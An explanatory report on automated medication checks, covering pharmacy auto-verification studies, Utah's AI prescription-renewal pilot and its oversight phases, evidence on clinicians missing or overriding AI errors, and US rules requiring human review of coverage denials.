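These results are reassuring only about large dosing errors. A dose-range check can't detect a duplicate order, a drug given for the wrong reason, or a normal dose that is too high for a child with failing kidneys. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 107 errors a pharmacist would have stopped.

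A conference abstract did make that comparison, with worse results. In *Auto-verification Resulting in Medication Errors in the Emergency Department*, Ellison, Moore and colleagues (2025) checked about 1,000 orders from one health system for the right drug, dose, frequency and indication, and for duplicates.

| Orders | Errors, auto-verified | Errors, pharmacist-verified | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
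|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, antibiotics and anticoagulants only | 32 of 251 (12.7%) | 10 of 251 (4.0%) | 3.3 (1.66–6.55) |
| Children | 14 of 251 (5.6%) | 4 of 250 (1.6%) | 3.48 (1.16–10.44) |

The error rate for auto-verified children's orders is about 17 times the rate that Todd and colleagues found, probably because Ellison and colleagues looked for more kinds of error. The relative risks may be too high or too low, because the two groups contained different drugs. The adult figures also cover antibiotics and anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), whose right dose often depends on kidney function. Vanderbilt doesn't auto-verify most antibiotics for adults, and these results are a good argument for that exclusion, but they provide less evidence about auto-verifying simpler drugs.

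In another conference abstract, *Impact of IV Electrolyte Autoverification Compared to Pharmacist Verification*, Gadson, Onyeji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 emergency orders for electrolytes, such as potassium or magnesium, given through a drip. They found no clinically significant errors with or without a pharmacist's review. The sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 2%, even if every order in it had been auto-verified. It also included only drugs that patients received, so any dangerous order that a pharmacist canceled would be missing.

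Auto-verification made those orders available three minutes sooner, but patients got the drug after 40 minutes with or without it. At Vanderbilt, Babcock and Nelson estimated that it saved 31 to 37 minutes over 16 doses, or about two minutes per dose. The main benefit is probably that pharmacists have more time for difficult orders, but none of these studies measured that.

### Taking a drug from the cabinet before a pharmacist's review

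Hospital wards keep many drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which are computer-controlled locked drawers. Normally, a nurse selects a patient and can take only the drugs approved for that patient. Hospitals also give certain drugs "override status." Emergency pharmacist Kyle Weant explains in Relias Media's *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk* that a nurse can bypass the usual approval and remove these drugs for any patient at any time, without a written order or a pharmacist's review.

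Emergencies require some way to give drugs before a person has checked the order. In Ellison and colleagues' study, verification took an average of 13.2 minutes for adult orders. That delay is harmless for many drugs, but a patient in cardiac arrest needs treatment almost at once. Weant calls bypassing verification essential but warns that it carries a much higher risk of a nurse taking and giving the wrong drug.

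In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt died after a nurse used such a bypass outside an emergency. A doctor had ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, for the 75-year-old woman, who was anxious about a scan. The nurse typed "VE" into a cabinet that listed drugs by their generic names, and Versed didn't come up. She switched to the bypass function, searched again and took vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those that control breathing. Vecuronium is a powder that needs mixing before injection, while midazolam is a liquid, and the cap of the vecuronium vial carried a warning about paralysis. The nurse injected the drug, and nobody monitored the patient, who died the next day. The details became public through a federal inspection in 2018 and a criminal trial in 2022, when a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

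The doctor's order was correct, so a pharmacist reviewing it would have had no reason to object. The bypass was dangerous because access to the drawer no longer depended on the order, so someone could search by two letters and get a drug that nobody had ordered for this patient.

Most of the safeguards Weant recommends address one of these failures. Cabinets can search brand and generic names together and display a warning before they release a drug. Hospitals can keep paralyzing drugs in separate lidded containers with clear labels. A bedside barcode scan compares the vial with the order and would catch a mistake like this one if the nurse used it. Weant also wants a team of doctors, nurses and pharmacists to regularly review the list of bypass drugs and check whether staff use the bypass only in emergencies.

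Auto-verification may reduce the need for cabinet bypasses, because when the rules release an order at once, the drug is available under the patient's name. Babcock and Nelson counted 11 bypasses among urgent orders at Vanderbilt in September 2021. In ten, the nurse took the drug before a pharmacist's review, and in only one before auto-verification. Eleven cases can't establish much, but they suggest that requiring a pharmacist to review every order could push some nurses toward bypasses, which are riskier.

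### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew a prescription. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can together suspend enforcement of such rules for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

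The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list still includes some drugs that can do serious harm, such as the anticoagulant apixaban and Joan Pruitt's glipizide.

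Suppose Joan lived in Utah and wanted to renew her glipizide. She would prove her identity through an outside verification service and upload a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software would match the name and read the dose, then check Surescripts' records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If the records contained a newer prescription with a different dose, the case would go to a Utah-licensed physician.

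Next, the software would ask Joan why she takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects she has had, and what else she takes. It would also ask about allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it found conflicting information or any sign of a complication, it would send the case to a physician. Joan could also ask for a physician at any point.

The weak point is the dispensing record, which can be out of date. The software would probably detect that Joan's doctor had halved her glipizide if he had sent a new prescription. But if he had only told her to cut the tablets in two, the record and the bottle would both show the old dose, and Joan's own answers would be the only safeguard left. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that an old prescription may still look active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug or changed its dose.

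Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. They are often better able than that physician to notice a problem, because they may know the patient. The original prescriber may not find out about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends no alert to the patient's own doctor, although the refill data go to Surescripts.

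A physician's review comes later, and covers fewer cases, as the pilot advances.

| Phase | Cases, in the signed agreement | Physician's review | Software's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Recommends |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward | Decides subject to review |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward | Decides alone in most cases |

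In phase two, the patient may already be taking the drug when a physician finds a mistake. The review measures the error rate and allows a correction, but it no longer prevents the error. In every phase, the prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the physician approves a refill either directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. In the later phases, the named physician may therefore never have looked at the case. The agreement protects physicians from state disciplinary action for being the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue.

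### What the first 250 cases count

Reports differ on whether the limit of 250 applies to patients, prescriptions or groups of drugs, partly because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement sets the limit at 250 patients across all drugs. The Office's FAQ describes the old rule as 250 filled prescriptions in total, which is slightly different because one patient may renew several drugs. Under the current rule, each group of drugs moves to phase two separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move.

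The new rule is a clear improvement. Under the old one, 250 cases spread over about 190 drugs would have averaged fewer than two per drug, and the pilot could have advanced with hardly any experience of anticoagulants. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, completing phase one for all of them would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

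The agreement lists as a benchmark how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum rate.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and 69% of the escalations, and considered the other 31% of escalations overly cautious.

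Some reports give 97% instead of 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and wanted more information about the other 9. A second physician then reviewed those 9 and considered about 6 of them appropriate. The 97% figure counts every renewal that at least one of the two physicians considered appropriate.

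The 91% is a better measure of agreement than the 97%, which includes every case where either physician agreed, so a second opinion can only raise it. The second physician apparently saw only cases where the first had doubts, and nobody reports a second review of the 91% to check whether the first physician had approved too readily. Including escalations, the first physician agreed with the software in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

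*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because confirming it would require two physicians to review the same ordinary cases independently. The comparison also doesn't show that either the physicians or the software were right.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the sample size, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, it would be about 89% to 93%.

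Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. They could notice a missing laboratory result, but if Joan had forgotten to mention her new dose, the physician would have seen the same misleading file that the software used. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes Michelle Mello's criticism in March that there were no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which partly answers that criticism.

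About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety at this stage, because a patient who becomes dizzy on an outdated dose may never connect the dizziness with the renewal.

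These results are also more modest than the state's earlier statement that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes critics' objection that this finding was not peer-reviewed. The figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, which Doctronic cites in its proposal to the state. That study found 99.2% agreement on treatment plans but did not test renewals.

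### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

The state's own licensing board for doctors objected most strongly. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and recommended immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

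State officials refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases, when no physician will review a renewal beforehand. The American College of Physicians has objected to letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

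The Office argued more fully in its May memorandum, where it compared the pilot with how renewals work elsewhere. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The Office also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them would lose access if Doctronic had to obtain a full medical record or hold a telehealth visit first. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but let them decline both.

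The comparison shows that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board suggests in its letter. But the Office concedes that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It also argues that full records would add little, because the drug list already excludes drugs that depend on laboratory results. Yet later in the same memorandum, it proposes requiring recent laboratory results for apixaban, two other drugs that affect clotting, and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. If these drugs need that safeguard, the original exclusions were less thorough than the Office assumes.

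Mello raised another objection, which applies even if every renewal is correct. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checkups, and easy renewals remove that reason to visit. The agreement limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician, so how much this matters depends on the limit for each drug. The pilot could also help patients who might otherwise stop taking a drug because they ran out and couldn't get an appointment, but the Office says on its pilot page that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

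The dispute led the state to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache remedies, and to set up a working group with the board. The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office's FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

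*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, though this is not an approval. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the Office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, so the agency could still step in later.

The pilot still appears to be in phase one. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still describes a physician approving every renewal. The original 12-month term ended that month, and the Office says any continuation requires a new decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on November 4 that the state had kept the program, but did not mention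 an extension or a move to phase two.

### What 250 reviews can establish

If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious error, this would show that serious errors are not very common, but they could still be too common for unsupervised use.

If a share p of all renewals contains a serious error, the chance that n renewals contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

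(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the same approximation as for pharmacy audits. With 250 reviews, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals could include up to 120 serious errors.

| Reviews with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 10,000 renewals |
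|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The 120 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a safe system and a fairly risky one could both plausibly complete 250 renewals without a serious error. This would happen about 78% of the time with a true error rate of 0.1%, and still about 29% of the time with a rate of 0.5%, or 50 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The 1,250 patients in the original phases one and two would provide much better evidence, although 1,000 of them would have received their renewals before a physician reviewed them.

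The calculation assumes the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 2.4%, or 240 errors in 10,000 renewals. This is a concern in Utah because the physicians worked from the information the AI had collected.

It also assumes that later renewals resemble the first 250. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered some escalations too cautious. That may be sensible, but the extra approvals would be cases the earlier version escalated. Reviews of that version provide little evidence about them, so a new count should start after any such change.

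Sampling in phase three would not make up for a weak start. If 50 of 10,000 renewals contained a serious error, a random 5% sample would include two or three of them on average, and a 10% sample would include five. Samples of that size are enough to reveal a sharp rise in errors after a few months, but most affected patients would depend on a pharmacist, their own doctor or some other form of surveillance to discover the problem.

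Utah has since approved more pilots with the same structure. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service, August AI, which also starts with review before release and screens patients for suicidal thoughts. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is bringing in third-party evaluators for its healthcare pilots. Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's by choosing a patient's first prescription, though only from eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay, a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the prescription reviews.

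The state's FAQ for this kind of pilot sets a minimum of 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before physician review can move to after the prescription goes out. Doctronic would fail with its 91% figure and pass with its 97% figure, so the state needs to specify which one counts. HealthDay reports that Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients, so even with a perfect record, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. That is easier to accept for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling than for apixaban.

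## How reliably do clinicians and pharmacists catch a machine's mistakes?

Clinicians and pharmacists miss many of a machine's mistakes, though how many depends heavily on the task. When experiments gave people wrong advice, the share of cases they still got right ranged from about 20% to about 90%. People also dismiss correct warnings. Utah's physician reviews and the pharmacist's check at the counter prevent harm only when the person notices the problem.

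### Why people dismiss good warnings and accept bad advice

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a serious problem. The pharmacy's software catches all five but also warns about 10% of the other prescriptions, close to the false-alarm rate of the model that Liu and colleagues tested in Shanghai. The pharmacist sees about 105 warnings, of which 5 are useful. If she dismisses them all unread, she is right about 95% of them but misses every serious problem. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss warnings out of habit and overlook the ones that could prevent harm.

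Highly accurate software causes the reverse problem. Suppose its advice is wrong in 5 of every 1,000 cases, while a pharmacist working alone would be wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the software. She will disagree with about 50 pieces of correct advice and nearly all of the 5 wrong ones, so the software will be right in about 91% of their disagreements. In any single disagreement, she is more likely to be right if she defers to it, but a pharmacist who always defers catches none of the errors. To catch them, she has to recheck the prescription or the chart in all of the roughly 55 disagreements, knowing that she will turn out to be wrong in about 50 of them.

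### How often doctors are right to dismiss an alert

Doctors dismiss most medication alerts in many systems, and Ong and colleagues cite rates of up to 95%. The dismissal rate is a poor measure of safety unless someone also checks whether each dismissal was right for the patient.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether prescribers were right to dismiss drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, the practices' system generated 24,849 alerts, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen dismissals from each of the 62 prescribers who dismissed alerts most often. Of these 496 dismissals, 338 (68%) were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (about 45 cases), a dangerous drug reaction called serotonin syndrome (34),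 and heart damage (26).

These figures measure risk and don't show how many patients were harmed. More typical prescribers might have done better than the 62 who dismissed warnings most often. Even so, a wrong dismissal rate of nearly a third is worrying, because the system had already filtered out many unimportant warnings.

Counts of accepted alerts can also overstate how often physicians follow them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, which examined 20 frequently dismissed medication alerts, found that many physicians changed an order when the alert appeared and later re-entered the original. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as a dismissal, but a simple count from the computer log would have recorded the alert as accepted.

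Alerts still seem to help on average. Ong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based decision support improved prescribing behavior by 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%). That gain is small for the number of interruptions, and it depends on the alerts being right. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease care, cites an older study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors.

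### Checking pills with right and wrong advice

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for pharmacies. It tested the final visual check, in which a pharmacist confirms that the vial contains the prescribed pill. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled vials with reference images online, each checking 100 vials alone and 100 with AI advice. The advice showed half of the pharmacists only whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the software's certainty.

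The software normally identifies pills with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough wrong advice.

| Vial and AI advice | Vials per pharmacist with AI | Correct decisions, alone | Correct, with AI advice | Correct, with advice and uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
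| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row covers the most dangerous case, but it contains only 30 decisions per group. The gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is only two decisions (23 correct against 25), far too few to support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the uncertainty chart protects patients from wrong approvals. These numbers also can't establish that wrong approvals made pharmacists worse than they were alone. The evidence is much better for wrong rejections, with 240 decisions in each group. Pharmacists accepted only 81% to 86% of correctly filled vials when the software rejected them, compared with about 95% normally.

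In the escalation rule from earlier, r was the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Both groups together caught 48 of the 60 wrong approvals, which would make r about 0.8. This is probably optimistic for a real pharmacy. The pharmacists sat in a quiet place with one task, and they had good reason to stay alert because the advice was wrong so often. At the software's normal accuracy, errors would be much rarer and the pharmacists' attention would probably drift.

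The software's errors are also hard for people to see. In a later experiment with the same kind of pill recognition, 93% of the software's wrong identifications confused pills of the same color and shape (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*). A tired pharmacist is likely to confuse the same pills. If so, the mistakes of the person and the machine are not independent, and a second check adds less protection than one would calculate from their separate error rates.

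### Wrong advice in diagnosis

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found some of the largest effects of wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

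People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the AI label. Reading a colleague's conclusion before examining the file could therefore sway a second reviewer too.

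The clearest test with a language model is a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

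According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger than the measured effect. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no AI advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each unaided, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

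Physicians abandoned correct answers much more often when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong answer. When a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive. Those already persuaded by the model's answer may have read its sources more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still a warning for coverage review, where a suggested denial often cites a real guideline that doesn't fit the patient.

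In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw AI advice. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include cases where the advice was right or the expert already agreed with it, so the 7% isn't comparable with the share of wrong advice that physicians accepted in other studies. The experts also corrected 29 wrong judgments after seeing the advice, so it did slightly more harm than good on this measure.

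Evidence from actual practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in working clinics, was more reassuring. Its researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from notes by doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, although they could still have adopted wrong ideas and expressed them in their own words.

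### Do the proposed remedies work?

Reducing useless alerts has the simplest rationale. In the opening example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would leave about 15 warnings instead of 105, and a third of them would be useful. Better information can prevent some useless alerts. When Liu and colleagues gave their model the official package insert for each drug, the number of prescriptions with a false statement in the model's output fell from 42 to 10 out of 213. Without the inserts, many of the false statements were invented drug interactions or wrong dosing advice. Similarly, a record that the patient has already tolerated a drug can identify a false allergy alert. But fewer alerts do not guarantee better responses, since the Harvard practices had filtered theirs and still had many inappropriate dismissals.

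Some experimental evidence supports displaying the software's uncertainty. In the pill experiment, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart rejected more of the wrong pills that the software had rejected, and generally decided faster, than those who saw the plain advice. But they also rejected more correctly filled vials that the software had approved.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The model's advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on evaluations by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

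The result is promising, but the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two signals. The errors were also artificial. Three other models may easily recognize a mistake that a researcher inserted, but do much worse on a natural mistake that they would have made themselves. Written explanations look less useful than a warning about confidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

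Requiring a reason for each dismissed alert has the least evidence behind it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined why prescribers dismissed alerts, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether giving a reason changes anyone's decision. Asking for a reason only when a person disagrees with the software also risks encouraging agreement, because agreeing takes less work. That may be acceptable for a pharmacy safety warning, but it would favor denial when an insurance reviewer has to justify approving care that the software suggested denying.

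Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice should limit anchoring, but the results conflict. Kim and colleagues describe one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when AI advice came after their first judgment, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely revised their first judgments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also answered first, but they still abandoned more than a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

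Kim and colleagues' experiment with 50 pharmacists measured trust rather than accuracy. When the software wrongly rejected a vial, pharmacists' trust fell slightly more if the software interrupted only to disagree than if its advice had been visible from the start. The difference was about two points on a 100-point scale. Regardless of these results, recording the first judgment lets an organization count how often the software changes a decision for better or worse, which it can't do from a sign-off alone.

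Training alone is not enough to ensure that physicians catch AI mistakes. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. More time may not solve the problem either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Reviewers' time and authority also matter for other reasons.

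### Person alone, machine alone, or both

People make many errors without a machine's help, so evidence that they miss a machine's errors is not by itself a reason to exclude the machine. In the study by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists working alone failed to reject nearly one in five wrong pills. It is more useful to compare a person alone, a machine alone and the two together, which four of these studies allow.

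| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging 213 outpatient prescriptions in Shanghai | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Finding 91 errors in invented hospital cases in Singapore | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Checking pills, with deliberately weakened software | 91.3% | 82% | 93.1–94.2% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

In Shanghai, the pharmacists improved on the model by removing false alarms. The model flagged 77 prescriptions, 15 of them wrongly. The pharmacists dismissed 11 warnings, 10 of them correctly, and accepted the other 5 false alarms. Because the model flagged every prescription with a problem, the study could not show whether the pharmacists would notice one that the model had missed. In Singapore, about 35% of the problems that the model reported were real, compared with 57% when pharmacists used it. Pharmacists using the model also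 found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, while the model alone found 52%, although the overall differences were not statistically significant.

In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the model was right in 644 of 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They rejected correct advice in 61 cases where their own first answer was wrong, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 17, so relying on the model too little reduced their accuracy more than relying on it too much. However, the questions came from public benchmarks that the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newer cases, a version of the system using Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time, so deferring to it on those questions would be much riskier.

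*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* reports that AI did help physicians in two later trials, but physicians using AI still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

Pill checking may be the best candidate for more automation. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 vials contain the wrong pill, and the software correctly judges 98.5% of the right vials and 98.5% of the wrong ones. At the catch rates in Lester and colleagues' experiment, a pharmacist alone would release about 2.8 wrong vials, and a pharmacist with the plain AI advice about 1.3. The software alone would release only about 0.2, fewer than the pharmacist with advice, because pharmacists sometimes approve a vial that the software has correctly rejected.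 The software would also reject about 15 correct vials, which someone would have to recheck.

This illustration is rough, since pharmacists would probably defer more to software that was nearly always right. It still suggests treating the two kinds of disagreement differently. A pharmacist should be free to stop a vial the software approved, but releasing one it rejected could require a second person.

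The case for keeping both the machine and a human reviewer is stronger when the decision depends on the patient's circumstances. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the coded records of 277 patients in England's public health service. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right response for only 47% of patients. It failed to fit its advice to the patient or to how care works in practice about six times as often as it made a factual error. A single clinician did the grading with the model's answers in view, so anchoring could have affected the grades too.

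Normand and colleagues also cite the largest real-world comparison, a trial by Korom and colleagues covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI "safety net" made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The trial detected no harm from the AI advice, but differences in patient outcomes were small and not statistically significant.

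None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers. Reviewing Joan Pruitt's denial is more like a medication review than a pill check. Her metformin history was missing from the file, so even a careful reviewer would have found the suggested denial consistent with the file. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask Joan or her doctor.

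## Where does the law require a person to decide before coverage is denied?

In the United States, private Medicare plans must have a licensed professional review any denial based on medical necessity, and a growing number of states have similar rules for the insurers they regulate. Most of these rules let software approve requests on its own and don't cover denials for other reasons. They also differ on whether the professional must make the decision, review it or only approve it, which matters most when software has already suggested a denial.

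### Private Medicare plans

The main federal rule on who must review a denial is 42 CFR 422.566(d), a Medicare regulation that FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025. When a Medicare Advantage plan expects to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or "other appropriate health care professional" must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license, enough medical expertise for the case, and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The rule also covers partial denials, such as approving only 10 of the 20 rehabilitation days a doctor requested.

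Neither the regulation nor Medicaid's rule for managed care plans mentions AI. The regulation requires the professional, who doesn't have to be a physician, to review the denial, but it doesn't prohibit software from proposing it. Medicaid's rule is worded more strongly. According to KFF, it requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services.

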